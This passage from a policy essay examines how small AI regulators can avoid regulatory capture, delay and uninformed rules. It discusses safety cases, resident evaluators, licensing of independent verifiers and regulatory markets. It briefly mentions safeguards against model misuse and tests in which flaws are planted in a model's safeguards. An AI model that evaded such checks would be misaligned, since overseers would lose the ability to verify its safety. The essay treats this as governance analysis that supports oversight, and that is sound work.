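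So waiting is a poor choice for an office that has no staff to run tests or study incidents, because it will know little more next year. Colorado's attorney general could learn almost nothing about "reasonable care" from a law that never operated. An agency also has less reason to wait if it can amend its rules quickly. If the agency in the example could fix a wrong rule after two years instead of five, acting now would give the public 4.8 years under the right rule, compared with 4.4 if it waited until it had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right rule.

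## Do regulated companies end up writing the standard?

An agency that waits in order to learn will probably learn largely from the companies it regulates. A developer with its own safety policy can also give the agency a finished draft of the standard, and an office with ten employees has good reason to use it. This might save the agency some effort without harming the public, or it might be the start of regulatory capture, and an outsider may not be able to tell which for years.

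### What would count as proof

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. For example, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks and stricter where trucks competed with railways for short journeys. Engstrom (2013) summarises the classic explanation for such results as unequal stakes and an unequal ability to organise. Suppose a lax rule saves five developers $10 million each and costs 100 million people $1 each. The public loses twice as much as the developers gain, but the developers will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, and hardly anyone will oppose it over a $1 loss.

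Stigler looked for capture by asking who gains from a rule. But safety rules that make people willing to fly benefit both airlines and passengers, so an industry's gain doesn't by itself show capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore expect anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in Wallach).

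Few accusations of capture come with all of that evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014) acknowledge in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that scholars find it very hard to show that capture exists, or how far it goes. Even the first step, defining the public interest, is disputed. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the purposes of the statute as one possible measure. This works fairly well for New York's age-check rules, since the legislature plainly wanted to keep minors away from addictive feeds, but badly for frontier AI frameworks, because legislators based that duty on what developers were already doing. An agency could carry out the statute faithfully and pass this test even if the companies had, in effect, written the duty themselves.

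### Influence without favours

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by sending an agency more technical material than it can handle. US procedure encourages this, because an agency that ignores a serious criticism may lose in court, while commenters face no penalty for sending too much. Suppose a developer submits 3,000 pages on a proposed data cap and the agency's only engineer can check 50 pages a day. Checking that one comment would take 60 working days, or about three months. A small campaign group can't afford to hire someone to check it, so a mistake may go unnoticed.

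James Kwak, who studied financial regulators, used the term "cultural capture" for officials adopting an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire their status or belong to the same social circles. Carpenter and Moss's test could miss this because it requires intent by the industry. An official who admires AI researchers may believe whatever they say about their models without any company having planned it, and the resulting rule could be just as weak as if a company had.

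### Do rules move towards business comments?

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with about 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other commenters. This fits Stigler's theory, but it could also have happened because businesses sent better evidence, since the comparison did not assess whether the changes were justified.

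Later research makes the answer less clear. Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. When an agency cited a comment, it made no matching change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of cases. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love interprets as building a record for court. A long reply to a developer's comment is therefore poor evidence that the developer changed the rule.

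Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, which suggests that businesses were not overwhelming agencies with research. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Commenters other than businesses also cited their own work heavily. Of the 38 commenters who made 55 per cent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses.

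This is some evidence against information capture through public comments, but citations are an imperfect measure of it. A developer that reports how much traffic its servers handle has nothing to cite, and an agency can't check that kind of claim. The analysis also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put thousands of pages of material. And since many of the proposals never became rules, the researchers couldn't measure whether the comments affected the final rules.

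Two state rules from 2026 offer small tests of industry influence because their drafts are public. New York's attorney general did not loosen the error limits for age checks, and Colorado's October draft on automated decisions added a presumption that business opposes. But New York's legislature dropped its ban on releasing models that create an "unreasonable risk", and it did not have to publish and answer comments first. A company that expects to lose before an agency may prefer to change the statute. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a new political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

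### Officials who change sides

Regulators might also go easy on companies that could hire them later. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large sample of public CVs to track moves between US banking regulators and private jobs. They found that more officials left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which suggests that employers wanted people who understood the rules. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have left when enforcement was light.

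The researchers call this explanation "regulatory schooling". It is more reassuring than an exchange of favours, but if it is right, officials have a reason to prefer complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable. State-wide figures could also hide individual exchanges of favours. The researchers found that regulators lost more people to the private sector during booms, and over time had more trouble keeping highly educated staff. This may matter more for AI, because a new AI office is trying to hire during one of the largest investment booms in history.

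People also move from industry into government. DIGIT's first employee used to run compliance at an AI security company, and critics could see that as a warning sign. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a formal model to show that hiring someone from an interest group can reduce the group's influence. One plausible reason is that an agency with its own expert no longer has to ask the industry for help. The benefit depends on the expert staying, and one policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after by industry.

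### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, research and campaign groups. They asked which channels companies were using to influence US AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information gets out | 9 |
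| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The flood of information that worried Wagner came up in only one interview, and no interviewee said that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak found they did with the financial industry. Companies withholding information seemed to be a bigger problem than companies sending too much. One expert gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. However, no interviewee worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, and there was little US regulation to capture at the time, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies tried to influence policy than of whether they succeeded.

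Still, the experts were right to worry that voluntary policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. Two years later, California required large developers to publish similar frontier AI frameworks, and New York followed. A former congressional staff member had suggested that big companies might want the law to codify their existing practices so that competitors would have to match them.

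Whether this harmed the public depends on what legislators would otherwise have done. Copying the companies' policies was probably better than passing no law, but it may have been worse than New York's original ban on unreasonable risk. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep rivals out. It is more concerned with other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, which could press a regulator to protect them from AI. An agency that has trouble judging a developer's claims could have as much trouble judging claims from these groups.

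The number of reported attempts to influence regulators is weak evidence of how often those attempts succeed. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. But one of the most common mechanisms was disregarding existing laws, which a company can do without influencing a regulator. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers found lobbying in 40 per cent of the 25 articles taken from a collection compiled by experts, but in 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. They state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

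### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

In Europe, companies help write the standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, run a joint committee called JTC 21 that is drafting the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. They don't publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) counted 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent.

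The sample could be misleading because the European Commission puts the committee's membership at more than 200. If there were 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39 to 67.5 per cent, depending on who the 57 members outside the sample are. Consultants may be overrepresented, since those looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise a committee seat on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias.

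The European Commission has given differing accounts of how many of the experts come from industry. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) accepted that industry was the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In a later reply to the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but it gave no response rate. Both accounts could be roughly right if some consultants described themselves as independent.

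CEN and CENELEC's reply, attached to the Commission's, deals with openness rather than numbers. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the bodies doing the work, but anyone interested can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. They also point to a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, which they say go beyond their usual practice.

Counting committee members is a crude way to measure influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people actually write the standards. Another expert had seen people from seven countries support the same view, then realised they all had the same line manager. However, a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects.

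A dispute in that area is better evidence than the headcounts because its outcome is known. According to an insider, large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard, which treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The insider said the standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

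The statute provides a clear benchmark, and the proposal departed from it in a way that would have suited companies. But the proposal failed. Experts on the committee objected, and the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The Commission had officials who could read a technical document and recognise that it used "risk" in the wrong sense. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and late standards later helped to justify postponing the high-risk duties. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but nobody has shown that they planned it.

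### How the EU's code changed between drafts

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the companies that make the models got separate workshops with the independent experts in charge. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports on an investigation in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that big technology companies had "structural advantages from early on".

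The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues cite this kind of change as evidence that drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The final code leaves discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but requires them to consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

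The weakening of the third draft moved the code towards what companies wanted. The AI Act partly supports the critics, since its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and even a simple hiring program can discriminate on a large scale. The experts may have narrowed the list for that reason. Showing capture would require evidence that the companies' requests, rather than the legal argument, persuaded the drafters. The finished code also did not satisfy every company, since Meta refused to sign it.

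### Facts that only companies have

The argument for letting companies help write standards is that they have information regulators need. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. For frontier AI, developers have most of the data. The European Commission declined to apply its usual conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude anyone who supplies AI systems, along with their expertise. The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw would rather have the Commission lead the writing of politically disputed standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Even then, the Commission would have to ask companies how their systems work.

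Companies can mislead regulators with accurate figures because they choose which facts to send. Suppose a developer tests a safety filter against ten kinds of attack. Eight get through 1 per cent of the time and two get through 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 6.8 per cent. If the developer reports only the first eight, the average drops to 1 per cent. An official can ask for a list of all the tests the company ran without understanding the filter, but must think to ask and have the power to demand an answer.

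It also matters whether the company chooses the safety target or only supplies evidence that it has met one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer argues that its system is safe enough and a reviewer assumes it isn't until convinced. The paper's illustrative target is a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. If the developer chooses that target instead of the agency, it has written the standard, however honest its evidence is. Buhl and colleagues note criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so hard to review. That risk would be greater for an agency with limited technical capacity.

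### Telling advice from capture

Counting how many changes to a draft favour industry, as critics often do, can mislead. Suppose an agency's first draft contains ten mistakes that make it too strict and ten that make it too lax. Companies point out nine of the strict ones and keep quiet about the lax ones, while a few unpaid researchers find two of those. The agency corrects all eleven. Nine of the eleven changes favour industry, although every change was right and the agency treated both sides equally. The public gets a rule with eight lax mistakes and one strict one. Excluding companies would not have helped the agency find those eight, but paying more people to look for them might have.

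A better sign of industry influence is whether the agency holds all sides to the same standard of evidence. If it accepts a developer's unsupported estimate but demands a full study from a security researcher, it is favouring the developer. Meeting records also help, particularly if the agency drops a requirement after a private meeting and its published explanation contains no new evidence. Access alone, such as the banks' many meetings with regulators on the Volcker Rule, is weaker evidence of influence.

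Officials can also compare what a company tells them with what it does elsewhere. If a developer says it would be unworkable to require two employees to approve any copying of model weights, but has promised a military customer the same control, the agency should ask why. Agreement between opponents is useful too. If a developer that would have to pay for a safeguard says it is affordable, that is stronger evidence than the same claim from a vendor that sells it.

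The last sign of capture takes longer to appear. Suppose an agency loosens its daily cap on outgoing data because a developer shows that its equipment can't work under the original limit. Two years later, the developer replaces the equipment. If the agency was acting on advice, it should be willing to tighten the cap. If it leaves the cap alone after someone points out that the reason for loosening it has gone, and does the same with other rules, capture becomes a much more likely explanation.

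## What helps an agency with few experts write sound rules?

An agency depends less on a developer's account of its own model if it has someone who can check that account. The agency can hire an expert, borrow one, or require the developer to prove its claims. The legislature can also decide in advance what happens if the agency misses a deadline. Each remedy helps with at least one of the three feared results, but several make another one worse.

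| Remedy | Capture | Delay | Technically uninformed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay, funded by fees | Worse if companies negotiate what the fees buy | Less | Fewer |
| Separate technical institute | Less reliance on company data | Little effect | Fewer, if the regulator uses its work |
| Default rule for missed deadlines | Depends on who gains from the default | Less | More, if the agency rushes |
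| Safe harbour with an expiry date | Worse if companies write it | Less | Fewer than with a permanent one |
| Safety cases | Worse if reviewers rely on the developer | Less before the duty starts, more at each review | Fewer, if reviewers are competent |
| Private verifiers | Worse if the developer chooses and pays | Less, once licensing is done | Depends on who judges the verifiers |

### Hiring experts

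Paying engineers more would cost an AI office little by the industry's standards. If the office hired 20 engineers at $400,000 each, about twice the top of the ordinary federal scale in 2025, the extra cost would be about $4 million a year, or $800,000 per developer if five developers shared it. But good salaries can't make up for too few posts or an overly cautious reading of the agency's mandate. After about a third of the SEC's staff had left in three years, Congress let the agency exceed the federal scale in 2002, but the SEC still failed to restrain Bear Stearns.

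Fees like New York's can cover these salaries without a yearly budget fight. They create a risk of regulatory capture when the companies paying them also negotiate what the agency does in return, as device makers do with the FDA's review times. A legislature can avoid this by setting the fee formula in the statute and leaving out speed targets.

The experts could also work in a separate institute that tests models but can't punish anyone, which might make developers more willing to share information with it. Congress tried a similar split for workplace safety in 1970, when it created a research institute, NIOSH, alongside the regulator, OSHA. NIOSH has recommended exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, yet most of the limits OSHA enforces date from the early 1970s. In 1989 OSHA tried to set or tighten 376 limits in a single rule, relying heavily on outside experts' lists. A federal appeals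 court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each chemical that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible. An AI regulator that copied an institute's test thresholds into a rule could lose in court for the same reason unless its own staff could explain them.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when governments regulate new technology with laws written for something else. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations, but these gave the next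 developer no standard to follow.

A single agency covering AI, social media and cloud computing could move the same engineers between these fields as the work required, but it would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, probably the closest recent precedent, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. It issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, just before the new statutory mortgage requirements would have taken effect without them. Gathering the government's experts in one agency also makes it easier for a hostile administration to get rid of them. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

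### What happens if the agency is late

The mortgage deadline worked partly because missing it would have had consequences for the bureau. Congress had used a stronger version in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which gave the FDA two years to write rules for food labels. If the FDA was late, its own proposals would become the final rules. The FDA missed the deadline in November 1992 during a dispute with the Department of Agriculture, and the proposals became final. The FDA's finished rules replaced them in January 1993, before any company had to print a new label.

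Finishing two months late is a good result when the average federal agency finishes more than a year late. But the FDA had many food experts, and its proposals were good enough to serve as law for a while. A ten-person AI office might publish a poor proposal, and its mistakes would then become binding by default.

The content of the default also affects whether developers want the agency to be late. Suppose a statute says that if the agency has issued no rule after 180 days, every large developer must have two employees approve any copying of model weights and must let an outside team test each model before release. Developers who found these requirements clumsy would press the agency to finish and would send it the information it needed. If the default is no duty at all, as with the FRONTIER Act's requirement to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), developers have an incentive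 to delay the agency and withhold information. But under a strict default, an agency facing pressure from every developer may issue a weak rule just to end the default.

Safe harbours reduce the harm from delay while the rest of the duty is unsettled, but they can outlast their usefulness, as the sample clauses for bank privacy notices did. An expiry date helps because developers face an uncertain duty again if, for example, a safe harbour for testing methods lapses after two years, which gives them a reason to help the agency update the safe harbour. An expiry date on the duty itself would instead give companies a reason to stall until it lapsed.

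Fixed review dates achieve little unless someone can enforce them. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years. The EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 per cent after a court had ordered a review. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of its framework rule would be easier to enforce if the bill required the official to publish a decision, with reasons, each time, as it does for the coverage thresholds, which are reviewed every two years.

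### Making the developer prove it

An agency can avoid writing detailed rules by requiring each developer to submit a safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. For example, a developer might try to show that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. It could argue that the model isn't capable enough, and support this with test results and the views of outside biologists. The scope might cover only access through the developer's own servers, for one year. If the developer released the model's weights, it would need a new safety case.

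Under an ordinary rule, the agency has to show that the developer broke it, so a release tends to go ahead when an official can't decide whether it is safe. Requiring approval first makes waiting the default. Nuclear plants, offshore oil installations and railways in some countries operate under such a requirement. New York and California don't require anyone's approval before release, so a safety case there could only inform the state or serve as evidence afterwards.

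Safety cases move an agency's work from drafting detailed rules to reviewing developers' safety arguments. Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI because there are few developers, they can afford the cost, and nobody yet knows which precise practices make a model safe. They also see a risk of regulatory capture. Reviewing requires judgement, which leaves room for favours, and an agency that never has to specify good practice may not learn what it is. However, formal rulemaking may give lobbyists an easier target than a series of separate reviews.

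There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. In one of the worst failures, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and a later inquiry found that the company had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence, which had far more technical staff than any AI office, accepted it anyway, as did the independent adviser. Someone with no technical training could have counted the unresolved hazards, but the reviewers apparently assumed that an old aircraft with a good record was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

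The task will also get harder. Developers of early models could argue that their systems weren't capable of causing a catastrophe, and testers could check that fairly directly. Once a model is capable of causing one, its developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established way to support either argument. An agency could reject all such arguments until the science improves, but it would need the confidence to tell a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that its evidence wasn't good enough.

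### Outside reviewers and resident evaluators

An agency that lacks people to review safety cases could let outside reviewers do it. Since the late 1990s, makers of many moderate-risk medical devices have been able to pay an accredited outside firm to review a 510(k) submission. The firm sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision within 30 days. The FDA's own staff continued to review permanent implants and life-supporting devices.

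The outside-review scheme saved the FDA less work than Congress had hoped, because FDA staff often repeated the reviews. In 2017 the FDA committed to stop doing this routinely and to train and audit the outside firms more closely. Companies have used the option for only a small share of submissions. Still, the FDA could tell when an outside review was poor, because its staff did the same work every day. An AI office that borrowed all its reviewers would have no reviews by its own staff to compare with theirs.

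AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, including METR, that would work inside the company within agreed limits. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

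Evaluators inside a company can see unreleased models and ask the engineers who built them what went wrong. New York's DIGIT office has no clear right to do either. But these evaluators don't work for the government, so an agency learns only what they publish or choose to share. A legislature could change this by making evaluators' access compulsory and giving the agency their unredacted reports.

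Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. The same could happen to resident evaluators, and rotating them every year or two would help.

Outside evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they investigate. METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident, an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an evaluator that needs free credits can't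 easily offend the company that supplies them. A government would also find it expensive to do this work itself. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute at most $10 million for fiscal year 2024, which would cover the computing for 25 investigations of that size.

### Can the agency judge a verifier?

The FRONTIER Act would license outside evaluators. The central objection is that an agency unable to define safety may also be unable to recognise a good verifier. The July U.S. House text requires an applicant for an IVO licence to submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The licensing official must then find "every element" of the plan adequate.

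The finding required for a licence is very demanding, and making it takes much of the knowledge that the IVOs were supposed to supply. Suppose a plan has ten elements and the official judges each one correctly nine times out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all ten correctly is only about 35 per cent. An honest official who couldn't make the finding would have to refuse every licence, and then no developer would ever have to retain an IVO. A less scrupulous official would repeat the statute's wording in an approval letter without properly assessing the plan.

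California gave its officials an easier task than writing standards for AI systems. The June version of its bill would have had a seven-member state commission write both a minimum standard and a more advanced one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission and both standards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider their expertise, their independence and how they manage conflicts of interest, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

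An official can check a biologist's qualifications without knowing how safe a model should be, but the independent verification organization (IVO) must then decide how safe is safe enough. The developer can choose which IVO to hire, or hire none, because the framework is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. Starting in 2029, a companion law will bar unregistered auditors from checking whether companies have the controls they need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them on the grounds that a California-only regime could fragment regulation.

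A developer may still want an audit, because under SB 813 a court hearing a claim for harm can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is better than a full safe harbour, which would protect a developer even if the auditor had missed something obvious. However, it gives developers a reason to look for the independent verification organisation (IVO) most likely to produce a clean report.

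An agency with few experts can get outside advice on licensing decisions. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel of biologists could tell the agency whether an applicant's test for weapons knowledge makes sense, and a few days of their time would cost very little. Some of the best candidates for these panels will have worked for developers or taken their grants, so the agency should ask panels for written reasons for their advice and publish any disagreements among members.

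The agency can also judge verifiers by their results. Under the bill, an IVO loses its licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This encourages IVOs to report problems, but it may also encourage them to report everything, and an official who receives hundreds of recommendations can't easily pick out the few that matter. If an IVO is wrong about a catastrophic risk, the agency would learn this from results only after the catastrophe that the law is meant to prevent.

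A better approach is to test IVOs on questions with known answers. Suppose a university team plants ten flaws in a copy of a model's safeguards, and each IVO applying for a licence has to look for them. An IVO that typically finds 90 per cent of flaws has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least eight of the ten, while one that typically finds half has about a 5 per cent chance. An official with no technical training can interpret that score. The test can't measure how well an IVO finds kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of, but it would expose a bad IVO before it got a licence. The bill also lets the official order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and a second team could carry it out.

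### Who pays the verifier

Conflict-of-interest rules also help, and there is good experimental evidence on how to design them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

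The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and repeating a measurement at a chimney is simpler than repeating an evaluation of a frontier model. But the American proposals are uncomfortably close to the old system. SB 813 lets an IVO take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to show its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding, but has each developer hire its own IVO. Even when payment doesn't depend on the result, an IVO has an incentive to report favourably if it knows it will lose the contract after a harsh report.

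The small number of clients makes this worse. If five developers share three IVOs, an IVO with two clients loses half its income when one leaves. The official would also hesitate to revoke a licence when only two other IVOs could take over the work. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would reduce an IVO's dependence on each client, but the official might need Congress to authorise it. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the IVO market, including its independence from the industry, so legislators would at least hear about these problems.

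The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is practical because few small organisations could insure themselves against a billion-dollar loss. But it removes another source of discipline, so the official's oversight would be almost the only thing keeping IVOs honest.

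### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) takes private verification much further. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Under the paper's design, the government sets required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every regulated company must buy the services of one. The private regulators write the detailed requirements, monitor their clients and can penalise them. These regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but the government withdraws the licence of any whose clients miss the required outcomes.

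This approach would give firms a commercial reason to invent better ways of regulating. A firm that built cheap software for spotting dangerous driving in a car's data could sell it to every manufacturer. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to build such software. They also want elected governments to make the choices about values that private standards bodies now often make.

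For some uses of AI, the outcome is easy enough to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Each set contains at least 500 questions. An official could score a private regulator's clients on such a test in an afternoon. A 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for offensive jokes but would be far too high for instructions on making a virus.

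Their example for frontier models shows how much harder the rest is. To license companies that test whether models can help with biological weapons, the government would require "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. A group of experts would decide what "high confidence" means and revise the definition as they learned more. That may be the best anyone can do, but it leaves the standard open and relies on specialists to define it, which is the task the government had found too difficult.

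Hadfield and Clark hope to make supervision manageable by having officials oversee five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. This makes sense for hiring software or lending, but in frontier AI there may be fewer developers than private regulators, so the extra layer saves the agency little. They acknowledge that competition will fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, and suggest limits on market share and a larger, international market as partial solutions.

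Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge two earlier failures of private oversight. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies gave high marks to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX but had too little money to supervise them properly, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments would still have to hire technical experts to oversee private regulators, though a market of such regulators might reduce the number of experts an agency needs.

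### A FINRA for AI

Some industry leaders prefer a single body to a market. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

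FINRA is a private body that brokers must join and fund, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Because it isn't part of the government, it can pay competitive salaries. A similar body for AI could probably hire engineers faster than the Commerce Department could, and it could revise a technical standard without a full federal rulemaking.

FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers, relies on supervision by the SEC and nearly a century of securities law. The SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. A similar private body for AI would need the same kind of supervision, which a new office with a handful of staff could not provide.

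FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. If five developers equally funded a similar body for AI, each would supply a fifth of its income. The companies that most needed checking would also know more than anyone else involved, and they could use the body's rules against smaller rivals. Giving outsiders seats on the board would help, provided they had their own technical staff.

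The American model isn't an obvious success either. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC's backing. FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, partly because its staff doubted they had authority over the certificates of deposit he was selling. Better Markets expects an AI version without an agency's backing to be even weaker.
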